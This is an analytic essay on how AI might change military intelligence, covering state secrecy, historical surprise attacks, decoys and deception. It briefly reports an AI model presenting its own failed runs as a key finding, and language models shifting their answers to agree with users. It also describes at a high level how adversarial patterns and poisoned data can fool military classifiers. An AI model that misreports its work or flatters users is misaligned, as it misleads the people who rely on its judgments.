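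Many researchers found other routes. In The China Project's *Cut off from China's data and info, overseas academics, analysts get crafty* (2023), several said they had been able to continue their work. Blocked websites are a modest obstacle for a government. Brussee tested all 13,508 official Chinese government sites from 14 countries and regions. About 91% opened from Shanghai, but fewer than half did from most places abroad. Only about 10% of sites blocked foreigners deliberately, and most other failures came from poor network connections. A spy agency could, like Brussee, send its requests through a computer in Shanghai.

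China's restrictions on military information hurt scholars more than spies. The only authoritative Chinese textbook on fighting a campaign dates from 2006, according to *The Blind Spots in Chinese Military Studies* (Morris, 2026). In February 2025 new rules banned people from posting online any undisclosed details of weapons tests, exercises and military units. In several of the dozens of unclassified wargames Morris has taken part in, colleagues playing China proposed extreme steps early on, such as preemptive nuclear strikes on American targets. China's doctrine and past behaviour suggest much more caution.

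Such misreadings are also dangerous for China. A scholar quoted in the South China Morning Post's *A portal to China is closing, at least temporarily* warned that foreigners without good information "tend to assume the worst about China". American officials have classified sources that correct some of these errors, but their allies and the scholars who advise them may lack such sources.

### What a closed state still reveals

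An army has to tell companies what it needs if it wants them to bid for its contracts. C4ADS's *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026) uses Chinese procurement contracts from as late as January 2026, almost a year after the new military rules. RAND (2026) could still study the PLA's plans for AI from the PLA's own publications.

Withheld documents can leave traces too. The State Council numbers its policy documents, so if numbers 5 and 7 are public, number 6 must exist. Later documents often cite the missing document's title, which may reveal its subject. Brussee and von Carnap used gaps in the numbering to measure what the government was hiding. Beijing could stop numbering its documents, but its own officials need to refer to them. It also needs to publish some rules to fight corruption, since citizens and companies can then report officials who break them.

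### The liabilities of a closed state

Systems that watch citizens can also help a foreign intruder watch the government, as Israel showed with Tehran's traffic cameras. Centralisation increases the risk. If 30 provinces keep separate police records, and an intruder has an independent 10% chance of getting into each system, the intruder will get three provinces' records on average but almost never all 30. If one system holds everything, the intruder has a 10% chance of getting all the records. The average share taken is the same, but a state that needs a complete picture before it attacks would much prefer the single system.

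In 2022 an anonymous hacker offered to sell what he said were Shanghai police records on a billion people. Democracies also build databases worth stealing. In 2015 the United States discovered that hackers had taken background-check records on more than 21 million people. A closed state generally has more live surveillance to steal, though its cameras also make it harder for a foreign intelligence officer to meet a source.

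Fear and corruption can also turn insiders into sources. Adolf Tolkachev, a Soviet radar engineer, gave the CIA weapons secrets for about six years, partly because Stalin's police had killed his wife's mother and imprisoned her father. An official who takes bribes may sell secrets or give them up under blackmail. Open societies produce traitors as well. The CIA officer Aldrich Ames sold the Soviet Union the names of American agents, and insiders have stolen from American AI laboratories.

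False reporting does different damage because it deceives the regime itself. During China's Great Leap Forward, local officials reported enormous harvests that did not exist. The government took grain based on those reports, which contributed to a famine that killed tens of millions of people. A spy who stole the national harvest figures would have gotten the same false numbers, though a satellite could have photographed the fields. A leader with good independent sources might therefore know some facts about a closed rival better than its rulers do.

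AI could make such self-deception worse. Haver warns that a model trained on ideologically biased analysis will very likely produce more of it, and that Chinese developers have an incentive to build compliant models because the PLA is more likely to adopt them. PLA researchers worry about invented facts and about foreign agencies planting convincing fakes, but they have less freedom to tell their superiors that the party's view of America is wrong.

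Openness makes errors easier to catch, because outsiders can check the evidence. For decades the CIA shared translations of foreign broadcasts and newspapers with universities, and outside experts helped interpret them. It ended that service in 2013. Morris proposes reviving it at the Library of Congress, arguing that readers cannot learn from machine translation which Chinese authors speak for the army. China Observers argues that European governments with unequal access to Chinese data may struggle to agree on a policy.

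### Withholding satellite pictures

Democracies have also tried to become less visible. During the war with Iran, Planet Labs delayed its Middle East images by 14 days, then withheld recent images of Iran and nearby conflict areas at the American government's request, according to Particle News. Vantor, another American company, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that it limits requests for images of areas where American and allied forces are operating. In November 2026 Washington was still pressing companies to restrict their images (Militarnyi, *U.S. Pressures Satellite Companies to Restrict Access to Middle East Imagery*, 2026).

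A two-week delay hides the location of an aircraft that changes bases every few days, but not that of a hangar. Besides the Chinese images, Iran has had help from Russian ones, as SatNews' *Russian Satellite Imagery Assists Iranian Targeting of U.S. Military Facilities* (2026) reported in September. Suppose American companies would give Iran an 80% chance of a usable picture on any day, Chinese ones 50% and Russian ones 20%, with each chance independent of the others and of previous days. Withholding the American pictures would lower Iran's daily chance from 92% to 60%, but it would still have a 94% chance of getting at least one usable picture within three days.

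Restrictions also hide information from the public at home. *US blocks satellite imagery to conceal the impact of its strikes* (Abdel-Ghani, 2026) relays a New York Times report on the pressure to withhold high-resolution pictures of conflict zones. Without these pictures, journalists and members of Congress find it harder to check whether a strike hit a missile store or a school. The American military also buys commercial images, including pictures of China's fleet (Novelly (2026), in *US military bought commercial satellite images of alleged narco airstrips*). If restrictions drove other buyers to foreign companies, some of the military's suppliers would lose business.

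Restricting other data has similar limits. The United States already blocks users in mainland China and Hong Kong from some government and military websites, but a foreign agency can get round these blocks as easily as Brussee got round China's. A 2024 law bars data brokers from selling Americans' sensitive data to China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, but a front company elsewhere may still be able to buy it. Moving forces more frequently works no matter who takes the picture. Asked in March about adversaries helping Iran with intelligence, Hegseth said that "ultimately we move things around".

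### If the leader is open, or closed

A democracy's openness mostly exposes its bases, budgets and suppliers. In a conventional war, that could offset much of its lead, because its forces depend on bases that the lagging state can study for years. Openness would matter less in a hunt for nuclear weapons, because democracies don't publish their submarines' patrol areas, their ciphers or their war plans, and public American budgets don't make Chinese launchers harder to find.

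The laggard could still use those budgets to prepare. A new class of satellite appears in congressional hearings and contracts years before launch, which gives a rival time to build decoys or change how its launchers move. Openness therefore weakens premise 4 most when the leader needs new sensors. Better software gives a rival less warning, although officials have told Congress a good deal about software projects such as Maven.

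A closed state with the same AI lead would find it easier to keep transparency one-sided. It could read what democracies publish while revealing less about its own sensors and models. It could also draw more freely on its companies. In China, for example, the Communist Party "collapses the boundaries between state, military, and private sector", according to *Red Lines* (2026), a report on Chinese AI. Rivals would still see the closed state's satellites and data centres, but they might learn too late what these were for. In 2021 China tested a nuclear-capable weapon that circled the globe before descending, and its sophistication surprised American intelligence officials.

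A closed state that led in AI would probably be better at locating an open rival's forces than at judging its politics. If a model's trainers had removed evidence that contradicted the ruling party's view, the model could count every American ship correctly and still be wrong about what Congress would do.

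## Why states with better intelligence are still surprised

Open societies misjudge their rivals too, sometimes even when they have the rival's own messages or plans. Before the attacks on Pearl Harbor in 1941 and on Israel in 1973 and 2023, the defender had excellent sources on the attacker. These cases test premise 3, that a state can turn traces into correct and timely knowledge, and the part of premise 5 that depends on leaders acting on what they know.

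### Pearl Harbor

American codebreakers had been reading Japan's main diplomatic cipher since the autumn of 1940. By late November 1941 the decrypts, known as Magic, showed that talks between the two countries were about to fail. On 27 November the US Navy sent its Pacific commanders a "war warning". It named the Philippines, Thailand, the Kra peninsula and Borneo as likely targets, but not Hawaii.

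One intercept did point to Hawaii. In September Tokyo had asked its consulate in Honolulu to divide Pearl Harbor into five areas and report which ships lay in each. The Army translated the message on 9 October, but nobody in Washington sent it to Admiral Husband Kimmel, who commanded the fleet at Pearl Harbor. Tokyo was asking about ships in other ports too, so the request did not seem unusual.

On the morning of 7 December, codebreakers in Washington decoded an instruction to Japan's ambassador to deliver a final note at 1 p.m., which was 7.30 a.m. in Hawaii. The Army's chief of staff, General George Marshall, sent a warning, but the radio link to Hawaii was down, so the message went by commercial telegraph and reached the commanders after the attack. In Hawaii, a radar crew had reported a large group of aircraft about 50 minutes before the first bombs fell. The duty officer assumed they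 were American bombers due from California.

Roberta Wohlstetter gave the classic explanation in *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962). She called the useful clues signals, and the irrelevant or misleading information around them noise. The signals are obvious to anyone who knows what happened next, but at the time each had several plausible explanations. Some of the competing evidence was correct. Japan was about to attack South-East Asia, and the signs of that made it easier to overlook the threat to Hawaii. Secrecy also hindered the analysts. Couriers showed the Magic decrypts to a few officials and took them back, so hardly anyone could compare a new message with last month's.

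The historian David Kahn disagreed with Wohlstetter. He thought the Americans had lacked evidence rather than overlooked it, because no message they could read in time mentioned an attack on Pearl Harbor. Japan had not told its diplomats about the plan, and its navy used a code that the Americans could barely read. After the war, U.S. Navy codebreakers decrypted Japanese naval messages intercepted in late 1941 and found strong hints of a surprise attack by aircraft carriers. Faster codebreaking might therefore have helped Kimmel more than better analysis of Magic.

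### Israel in 1973

Israel had better sources in 1973. Ashraf Marwan, the son-in-law of Egypt's late president Gamal Abdel Nasser, was passing secrets to Mossad. Israel had also planted listening devices in Egypt and called them the "special means". According to The Wilson Quarterly (2014), they could pick up conversations in the rooms where telephones and telex machines stood.

Israeli military intelligence believed that Egypt would not attack until it had long-range bombers and missiles to offset Israel's air force, and that Syria would not attack without Egypt. Israelis call this assumption the *conceptzia*, or concept. It had once described Egyptian policy fairly well, and some of Marwan's own reports supported it. But in late 1972 President Anwar Sadat decided to fight without those weapons. *Political Priorities, Poor Intelligence Tradecraft, and the Suppression of Dissenting Views*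 (Hanauer and Connell, 2024) explains that he wanted to trap Israel in a costly war and make it negotiate over the Sinai Peninsula, which did not require defeating it.

On 25 September 1973 King Hussein of Jordan secretly met Israel's prime minister, Golda Meir, and warned her that the Syrian army was in position to attack. An Israeli intelligence officer listened from another room, according to Brookings' *Enigma*. In early October Egypt massed troops along the Suez Canal for what it called an exercise. An Israeli lieutenant, Binyamin Siman-Tov, wrote two reports arguing that the exercise was cover for a real attack, but his superior did not pass them on.

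The listening devices might have settled the question, but they were off. One had accidentally fallen into Egyptian hands, so from June Israel used the others only intermittently, and only the head of military intelligence, Eli Zeira, could order them switched on (Israel Hayom, *The 'ears of the country' weren't listening*). In the week before the war, his chief analyst asked him several times a day to turn them on, according to Ginsburg in *New Yom Kippur War testimony details the failures*, but Zeira refused.

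The historian Uri Bar-Joseph, cited in The Forward's *In the Trenches, Panic and Disillusionment*, says the defence minister, Moshe Dayan, and the chief of staff, David Elazar, asked Zeira whether the devices were on, and he said they were. Historians still dispute whether he deliberately misled them. Either way, Dayan and Elazar thought Israel was listening, so they could take the lack of alarming intercepts as evidence that Egypt was not preparing for war, when in fact nobody was recording.

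Late on 5 October Marwan told the head of Mossad that the war would begin the next day. That gave Israel about ten hours, but it needed days to mobilise its reserves fully. Israel had called up some reserves that spring after earlier warnings, and no attack had come. Zeira had correctly judged war unlikely then, which gave his opinion more weight in October.

### The Hamas attack of 2023

On 7 October 2023 Hamas, the Palestinian group that governed Gaza, killed about 1,200 people in southern Israel. Ynetnews' *'Jericho Wall'* reports that Israeli intelligence found an outline of the attack plan, which the Israelis called "Jericho Wall", in 2018 and a detailed version in May 2022. Most senior officers who discussed the plan thought Hamas was using it to build up its forces and did not intend to carry it out soon. The chief of staff, Herzi Halevi, first heard of the plan after the attack. The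 head of operations had not been told either, according to Ynetnews' *IDF operations chief left in the dark on Hamas' Oct. 7 plan*.

In July 2023 a sergeant in Unit 8200, known as V., reported that elite Hamas battalions were practising twice a week to seize Israeli villages. She called this preparation for war, but a lieutenant colonel replied that the scenario was "imaginary". Soldiers who watched the border through cameras reported similar drills. Court papers described in Israel National News' *Gaza intelligence officer's explosive defense revealed* (2026) show that responsibility is still in dispute. Aryeh Amidror, the intelligence officer of the division guarding Gaza, says he ordered the search that found the exercises and called a discussion to challenge the usual view of Hamas. But he did not invite V., and he scheduled the discussion for after the autumn holidays, so it had not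 taken place when Hamas attacked on the last of them.

Five warning signs arrived the night before Hamas attacked Israel. One was that Hamas members had switched on Israeli SIM cards, which would give them reliable phone service inside Israel. The security service Shin Bet counted 45 activations from the evening of 5 October, according to Michigan Public (2025), but dismissed them because about as many cards had been activated a year earlier. Ynetnews' *There were 5 warning signs the night before the Hamas invasion* describes how officers found a harmless explanation for each of the other signs. They also feared that an alert would show Hamas that Israel was listening, so they did not raise the readiness of the division's 671 soldiers. The army's inquiry later concluded that the army could have done so without exposing its sources.

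Explaining the signs one at a time hid how unusual they were together. Suppose one night in 1,000 comes before an attack, and each sign is four times as likely on such a night as on any other. One sign raises the chance of an attack to only 0.4%, but five independent signs raise it to about 50%. The real chance was probably lower, because a single exercise could have produced several of the signs. But even a 2% chance would have justified waking the soldiers.

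A committee led by retired general Sami Turgeman reviewed 25 of the army's investigations. According to Israel National News, the committee concluded that the surprise did not result from a lack of intelligence, and that professional analysis of what the army already had could have prompted an alert. But the inquiry into the night before the attack describes large gaps in collection. Unit 8200 tracked senior Hamas leaders but not junior commanders, and it supplied no locations even when thousands of attackers' phones and radios were operating inside Israel. Hanauer and Connell add that the unit had stopped intercepting Hamas's walkie-talkies because it thought this was a waste of effort.

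Those gaps came partly from the assumption itself. Officers believed that Hamas wanted calm and could manage only a small raid, so they stopped collecting the evidence that might have proved them wrong. *Israel and the Politics of Intelligence Failure on 7 October* (Jones and Pinfold, 2025) traces the assumption to the government's policy of containing Hamas rather than removing it. The army's inquiries could not judge ministers, but in November 2026 Israel's new parliament voted 65 to 50 to give preliminary approval to a state commission that could (*Israeli lawmakers advance October 7 inquiry opposed by Netanyahu*, Al-Monitor, 2026).

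### Are such failures inevitable?

Richard Betts, an American political scientist, argued in *Analysis, War, and Decision* (1978) that intelligence failures are inevitable. Evidence of an attack is usually ambiguous, and leaders often reject correct estimates that conflict with their own view of the enemy. Most remedies also create new problems. If analysts always assume the worst, the army will be on alert so often that commanders stop taking warnings seriously. If an agency appoints a devil's advocate to argue against its conclusions, colleagues may ignore someone whose job is to disagree.

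Israel tried this remedy after 1973. The Agranat Commission, which investigated that surprise, recommended a devil's advocate unit inside military intelligence, called *Ipcha Mistabra*, Aramaic for "the opposite is plausible" (Al Majalla's *The fight over Israel's October 7 inquiry*). In the weeks before the 2023 attack, the army also set up "red teams" to question its assumptions about Hamas. At the end of September, they largely agreed with the prevailing view that Hamas's leader was not seeking escalation.

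Hanauer and Connell think better methods could have helped. They recommend structured analytic techniques, which make analysts write down rival explanations and check each one against the evidence. A RAND study they cite found that American intelligence reports using such techniques considered a wider range of outcomes, though that does not show the reports were right more often. But one Israeli battalion commander said an hour's warning would have let him close the roads and put the village security squads on alert, so better methods could have saved lives without producing certainty.

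How much Betts's pessimism matters depends on what a warning costs. An alert is worthwhile if

chance of attack > cost of the alert / loss it would prevent

If mobilising the reserves does a twentieth of the harm it would prevent, the government should mobilise when the chance of attack exceeds 5%. But at 6%, it would have about 16 false alarms for every real attack, and few governments could keep that up. Waking soldiers who are already on the border might do only a ten-thousandth of the harm it could prevent, so any chance above 0.01% is enough. Betts's argument is therefore strong for Israel in 1973, when only an expensive mobilisation would have been adequate, but weaker for the night of 6 October 2023, when minor precautions could have helped.

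### The correct warning of 2022

The United States predicted Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. CIA director William Burns went to Moscow in November 2021 to warn the Russian government against invading. In early December, American officials said Russia was planning an offensive with as many as 175,000 troops. On 18 February 2022, President Joe Biden said he was convinced that Vladimir Putin had decided to invade, and Russia attacked six days later.

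France and Germany could see the same troops and received much of the American intelligence, but they doubted that Putin would attack. France's chief of staff later said that the French services had expected the cost of conquering Ukraine to deter him. Although they were right about the cost, they misjudged Putin, much as Israel had misjudged Sadat. Many Europeans also remembered false American claims about Iraqi weapons in 2003, so even a government that interprets its intelligence correctly may not persuade its allies.

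The warning gave Washington time to prepare sanctions, send weapons and expose some of Russia's planned pretexts for war. It did not deter Putin, who attacked without strategic surprise. American officials also understood Russia's plan much better than they understood how well either army would fight, and they expected Kyiv to fall within days.

### What AI would have changed

AI would have helped least where nobody was collecting intelligence. It could not have analysed sound from switched-off microphones or walkie-talkie messages that Israel had stopped intercepting. An automatic record of which devices were running could have shown Dayan that the "special means" were off, but this would not have required AI.

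AI could have helped more with reading and comparing. In 1941 it might have checked whether Tokyo had asked any other consulate to divide a harbour into areas. In 2023 it could have compared each Hamas exercise with the stolen plan and updated the estimated chance of an attack with each new sign. V. had already connected the exercises with the plan, so AI's main contribution would have been to make such connections for every report. It might also have caught earlier preparations. According to Ynetnews, Hamas had come close to carrying out the plan at least twice in the previous two years, and Israeli intelligence did not notice at the time.

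Israel already had a tool for combining warning signs. Israel Hayom's *The errors made by the IDF didn't begin on October 7* (2024) describes an "indicators and warnings model", a list of unusual activities that together suggest what an enemy intends. An intelligence officer consulted it as soon as he heard about the SIM cards, but the army did not issue even its lowest-level intelligence alert. Military intelligence has since decided to revise its warning models, according to Ynetnews' *How Hamas outsmarted Israel*.

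AI trained on Israel's records could have made the same mistake as the officers. In those records, SIM cards had come on and no attack had followed, so a model would have learned that the cards were a weak sign of an attack. Many of the reports it learned from would also have come from officers who believed that Hamas wanted calm. The wording of a model's instructions could have caused the same mistake. An army planning document in late 2022 called a large assault from Gaza a "raid", and a model asked to estimate the size of the next raid might never have estimated the chance of an invasion.

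Language models also tend to agree with their users. In *SycEval* (2025), Fanous, Goldberg and colleagues disputed the answers that three commercial models gave to mathematical and medical questions. The models changed their answers to agree in 58% of cases, and ended up with a wrong answer in about 15%. Newer models may be harder to sway, but an officer who asks for evidence that Hamas is only holding another exercise will probably get some. It would be safer to ask several models to assess the signs without telling them what headquarters believes.

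AI models may also be overconfident. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argued in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that common tests encourage models to guess, because "I don't know" scores no better than a wrong answer. Newer models can still be confidently wrong. GPT-6 Astra, for example, presented its own failed runs to Epoch AI as a key finding.

Officials may also rely on the technology too much. By October 2023, 60% of Unit 8200's staff had engineering and technical jobs, twice the share a decade earlier, and the unit had cut Arabic specialists. Misbar's *Investigation Uncovers Decade-Long Use of Israel's Secretive AI System in Gaza Attacks* (2025), which summarises a Washington Post investigation, reports that two former senior commanders thought the focus on AI had contributed significantly to the failure. Roni Numa, the retired general who is investigating how the army handled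 "Jericho Wall", said he was shocked that serious people had believed speech-to-text software could replace an Arabic expert who knew the culture (Israel National News' *October 7th massacre* (2026)).

V. and the border observers saw the danger, and human officers dismissed their reports, so this evidence does not show that AI caused the surprise. But the emphasis on technology may have made such reports easier to ignore. The Jerusalem Post's *IDF increases use of AI for Hamas target acquisition as war continues* reports that this emphasis eroded a "culture of warning" in which even low-level analysts could easily brief top commanders. Israel also relied on technology at the border, where it had spent $1.5 billion on a barrier with cameras, sensors and remote-controlled guns, partly to need fewer soldiers there. Hamas destroyed the sensors or cut their power.

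AI could also help information reach the right people. On the night before the attack, most of the senior officers involved received only part of the intelligence, and the army's investigators thought that anyone who had seen all of it would probably have issued an alert. A system with access to every report could have put the intelligence together for Halevi. But agencies separate their secrets to protect sources, and a spy who got into that system could steal them all. A more limited system might tell two officers only that each had information relevant to the other.

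People with other priorities would still have made the decision. By Jones and Pinfold's count, Israel had 32 battalions in the West Bank and two around Gaza on the eve of the attack. Moving some back towards Gaza would have meant accepting more risk in the West Bank and admitting that the policy towards Hamas had failed. Commanders might have trusted an AI system more than a sergeant if it had a long record of correct warnings, but surprise attacks are too rare for any system to build that record quickly.

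## Hiding, deceiving and dispersing

In 1973 Egypt disguised its preparations for war as an exercise, without needing better technology than Israel's. A state that trails in AI can mislead the leader in many similar ways. It can hide true signs by burying its forces, moving them or keeping them silent, and create false ones with decoys, fake messages and planted files. These methods test premise 4, that the rival cannot restore concealment fast enough. They all have a drawback, usually that hidden and scattered forces are harder to command and use.

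### Hiding real forces

A tunnel blocks cameras and radar completely, but its entrances stay in the same place. In 2026 the United States and Israel trapped many Iranian launchers underground by bombing the entrances. Digging also produces heaps of rock that satellites can photograph, so the leader may know where a tunnel is even if it can't count the launchers inside.

Moving makes each sighting go out of date, but it wears out vehicles and crews and exposes them to radars that detect motion. If every hour of driving requires two hours of repairs and rest, only a third of the force can be on the road at once.

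A unit that keeps radio silence can still listen for orders, but its headquarters can't tell whether the unit received them or whether it has survived. Couriers and buried cables solve part of this problem, but a courier may take hours, and to use a cable the unit has to stay where the cable reaches.

Dispersal limits what any single discovery reveals. But every site needs fuel, guards and communications, and the people there know part of the secret. If each site has a 1% chance a year of being betrayed, a force spread over 50 sites has about a 40% chance each year of having at least one exposed.

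How much hiding and dispersing weaken a force depends on what the force is for. Soldiers who advance in ones and twos, as Russia's now do in Ukraine, can rarely break through a defended line. A nuclear force may need to fire only a few missiles to do unacceptable harm, so it can tolerate slow communications and the loss of many launchers. It still needs a way to get a launch order to scattered crews after an attack and to stop a crew from firing without one.

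### Choosing a hiding place at random

Game theorists study this problem as a search game. Suppose a crew hides a launcher in one of N shelters, picked at random with equal chances, and the searcher can check k of them before the crew moves again. The searcher's chance of finding the launcher is k/N, however it chooses which shelters to check. With 1,000 shelters and 50 looks, a superhuman planner and a novice both have a 5% chance. The searcher can guarantee itself that 5% wherever the crew hides by also picking shelters at random, so neither side can do better against a competent opponent.

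The limit applies only if the crew chooses evenly among its shelters. The crew described earlier spends half its nights in ten favourite shelters, so a searcher who knows this has a 50% chance of finding it with ten looks, instead of 1%. An AI model might be the only way to discover such a habit, but the crew can break it by rolling dice to choose each night's shelter.

The leader can do better by watching the roads, so that crews can't change shelters unseen, or by buying enough sensors to check nearly every shelter at the same moment. The laggard has to build the shelters and make each one a plausible hiding place, since a shelter with no road to it doesn't count towards N.

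### What a decoy costs each side

Decoys make the leader spend money on striking false targets. If a laggard has 50 launchers and 450 decoys that look identical to the leader's sensors, the leader needs 500 strikes to destroy every launcher. A better sensor that rejects 80% of the decoys would leave 90 of them and reduce the total to 140 strikes. If each decoy costs $100,000 and each strike costs $2 million, the laggard spends $45 million on decoys, and the leader still spends $180 million on striking the 90 that remain.

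| Decoys the sensor rejects | Strikes needed | Cost of strikes on decoys |
|---|---|---|
| None | 500 | $900 million |
| 80% | 140 | $180 million |
| 95% | about 73 | $45 million |
| 99% | about 55 | $9 million |

The decoys cost the laggard $45 million in every case, so they stop paying for themselves once the sensor rejects more than 95% of them. Below that rate, the laggard can buy more. To force 500 strikes from an attacker whose sensor rejects 80% of decoys, it would need 2,250 decoys, costing $225 million. The leader must also pay for the sensor, but it can then use the same software against every new batch of the same decoy.

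Decoys hurt an attacker that is short of weapons more than these costs suggest. With 140 missiles and no way to recognise decoys, it would hit 14 of the 50 launchers on average. The 80% sensor would let it hit all 50, as long as the sensor never mistook a launcher for a decoy. If the sensor mistook 4% of launchers for decoys, two would survive on average. In an attack on nuclear missiles, those two survivors could matter more than the 360 strikes saved.

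The war in Ukraine shows how quickly the cost balance between decoys and interceptors can change. *Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare* (Maurin, 2026) describes the unarmed drones that Russia has mixed into its air attacks since 2024. They are made of foam or wood and carry a lens that reflects radar strongly enough to make them look like armed drones. Each costs less than $10,000, while a Western interceptor missile costs from several hundred thousand dollars to several million. Ukraine then developed cheaper interceptors, such as the $2,500 Sting drone, which gave it the cost advantage without its getting any better at telling decoys from armed drones. A $300,000 missile costs 30 times as much as a $10,000 decoy, while a Sting costs a quarter as much as the decoy.

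A decoy also gets more expensive as more sensors watch it. An inflatable launcher may fool a camera, but it needs metal to fool a radar and a heater to fool an infrared sensor. Real launchers travel with fuel tankers and guards, so a lone decoy may look suspicious. One Chinese company sells inflatable, full-size radar vehicles with remote-controlled moving parts, according to Defense One's *To China's war planners, AI is just another thing to deceive* (2025).

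### False messages and planted files

Deceiving an eavesdropper can take just one radio call. Maurin, who served in a Ukrainian command post at Pokrovsk and now runs a company that makes decoys, recalls making such a call in January 2025. His unit knew that the Russians were listening, but not whether they had taken a certain trench, so he pretended to be in it and called for help. Two minutes later, a drone's thermal camera showed two soldiers and an unarmed third person coming out of a bunker there to look around, which told his unit that the Russians had taken the trench.

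Such a trick works only while the enemy trusts the channel, and it can confuse friendly units that hear the message. An army that keeps up false traffic for months has to tell its own commanders which orders are real, and each person it tells adds to the risk of a leak.

Planted files can mislead a thief, as in the earlier example of ten invented war plans beside a real one. They can also work as an alarm, because staff have no reason to open them and a thief who opens any two of the 11 plans must open at least one fake. *Game-Theoretic and Machine Learning-based Approaches for Defensive Deception* (Zhu, Anwar and colleagues, 2021) surveys similar methods for computer networks, including honeypots, which are decoy machines, and networks that reshuffle their addresses. These are digital versions of decoy and mobile launchers, and they can get in the way of a network's ordinary users.

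A rational observer will allow for lies. *A Game-Theoretic Foundation of Deception* (Zhang and Zhu, 2018) analyses a deceiver who knows the truth and can misreport it, with a penalty that rises with the size of the lie. In some situations the observer can infer the truth. For example, if it knows that a rival always claims ten more launchers than it has, it can subtract ten. In others the deceiver sends the same message whatever the truth is, and the observer has to investigate further. A laggard whose bases look identical whether they hold 20 launchers or 60 may therefore hide more than one that exaggerates every count.

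### Misleading the software

A laggard can also aim its deception at the leader's AI models. An image classifier calculates a score for each possible label from the pixels in a picture. Someone who knows how the classifier calculates these scores can design a pattern that changes them, so that the classifier labels a launcher painted with it as a lorry. To a person, it may still look like a launcher with odd paint.

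These patterns are much harder to use in the field than in a laboratory. In 2022 RAND, a research organisation that does much of its work for the Pentagon, judged that the risk to American military systems was lower than academic research implied. The deceiver needs detailed knowledge of the model and a practical way to get the pattern in front of it. Ordinary concealment is often cheaper and more effective. A laggard could get that knowledge by stealing the model's weights, but the leader could make the pattern useless by retraining the model.

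The Chinese military plans a broader campaign against enemy AI. Defense One describes a doctrine that targets data, algorithms and computing power. Troops learn to change how vehicles look to cameras, radar and heat sensors. Coatings and emitters can imitate another vehicle's profile, even its engine vibration. Other methods include feeding corrupted examples into the enemy's data and flooding its computers with noise.

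In one Chinese exercise in the Gobi Desert, the defending commander set out decoy guns and faked the signatures of whole units. The attackers' AI-assisted targeting system directed fire at the decoys. This revealed the positions of the attackers' guns, and the attackers lost more than half of their firing units. The exercise shows what Chinese officers are practising, but it is weak evidence of how well the same tricks would work on American software.

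In *The Data Is the Target*, Probasco (2026) warns that corrupting data as a military strategy could have serious consequences for civilians who use the same data. A laggard that corrupted public shipping records, for example, could mislead its own port officials. A system built to fool enemy sensors can also cause the enemy to strike civilians, and Opinio Juris' *Symposium on International Law and Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict* (2026) asks who would be legally responsible.

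### Kosovo in 1999

NATO's 1999 air campaign against Yugoslavia shows that an attacker can control the air and still badly misjudge what it has hit. A Yugoslav official quoted in The Independent's *Liberation Of Kosovo* said that crews fired their missiles and then replaced the batteries with mock-ups. By the time NATO found the firing point in its photographs and sent aircraft back, they were bombing the mock-up.

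Estimates of Yugoslav tank losses fell sharply after the war. NDU Press (2019), the publishing arm of the US National Defense University, describes how American and NATO officials lowered their figures. *Echoes From Allied Force*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, gives the Pentagon's June count, and Democracy Now!'s *Serbian Historian Responds to Pentagon Report* gives the number investigators found on the ground.

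| Who counted | Yugoslav tanks lost |
|---|---|
| US military leaders, in the last days of the war | Half of 300 |
| Pentagon, 10 June 1999 | 122 |
| Investigators' working draft, August 1999 | 14 |
| NATO reassessment, September 1999 | 93 hit, of which 26 were total losses |
| The Yugoslav general Nebojša Pavković | 7 |

In their draft, the investigators also confirmed the destruction of only 18 armoured personnel carriers, compared with NATO's claim of about 220, and 20 guns and mortars, compared with its claim of up to 450. They found evidence of 58 accurate strikes, compared with the 744 that NATO had called confirmed (Dejevsky, 2000, *Nato hits were only a tenth of those claimed*).

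The lowest NATO figure is probably too low. The investigators could examine only equipment that the Serbs had left in Kosovo, as Air & Space Forces Magazine's *True Blue* points out, so they would have missed any damaged tank taken home by lorry. But even if NATO hit 93 of the 300 tanks, more than two-thirds escaped. The counts don't separate mistaken claims involving decoys from those involving misses or two pilots reporting the same tank.

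Yugoslavia saved most of its tanks by hiding them but still lost control of Kosovo. NDU Press attributes President Slobodan Milošević's decision to give way to his desire to stay in power, the threat that more air strikes posed to the economy, and Russian diplomatic pressure. A lagging state can keep its army hidden and still lose the territory the army was meant to hold, if the leading state can hurt it elsewhere.

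### Kursk in 2024

Ukraine surprised Russia in August 2024, even though Russian surveillance was much heavier than NATO's had been in 1999. The surprise worked because the Russians could detect the troops near Kursk but not their purpose. Vehicles gathering near a border may be there to defend it, to relieve tired units or to attack. An army that can't hide a brigade may still be able to hide what the brigade is for by keeping its orders secret, which is much easier.

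According to *The Illusion of Transparency*, the surprise incursion tied down Russian forces for months and led to the deployment of about 12,000 North Korean soldiers. But a commander who keeps an operation secret by telling few people about it gives subordinates and allies little time to prepare. Better software might have persuaded Russia to take the possibility of an attack more seriously, but the software would still have needed some evidence that favoured an attack over the other explanations.

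### Does AI help the hider or the finder?

Edward Geist, a RAND researcher, thinks AI may help hiders more than finders. Geist and Blumenthal (2019) argued in *Military Deception* that the hider starts with better data. It can study its own launchers with every sensor it owns and then design decoys to match. The finder has to learn what those launchers look like from incomplete and noisy records, some of which the hider has faked. The hider can also add signs of forgery to its genuine radio traffic, so that software trained to spot fakes rejects real messages.

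Geist and Blumenthal called software that plans such deceptions a "fog of war machine". *Deterrence under Uncertainty* (Karadeniz 2025), a review of Geist's book of the same name, describes it as a whole system of deception that would combine AI-made fakes with false signals and radar tricks. In the past, commanders often preferred to spend their resources on direct attack, and enthusiasts improvised most deception. British planners in the Second World War still convinced Germany that the Allies would land near Calais rather than in Normandy, and AI could make that kind of planning routine.

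RAND's *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (Burdette et al., 2026) later developed the idea, advising the US military to look for ways to use AI in deception. ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable* explains that the software would direct swarms of decoys, generate fake radio traffic and move troops when no satellite was overhead. It would sometimes show the enemy real forces, if that would add to the confusion.

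The report also relies on a mathematical argument. Combining data from many sensors is NP-hard, which means that nobody knows a method that solves every large case quickly. If three satellites photograph the same ten vehicles at different times, there are about 13 trillion ways to match the vehicles across the three pictures, and the number grows extremely fast as the laggard adds decoys. But NP-hardness is about the hardest cases. If the vehicles are far apart, software can find a good match quickly without checking every possibility. Decoys help most when they crowd the scene so much that these shortcuts fail.

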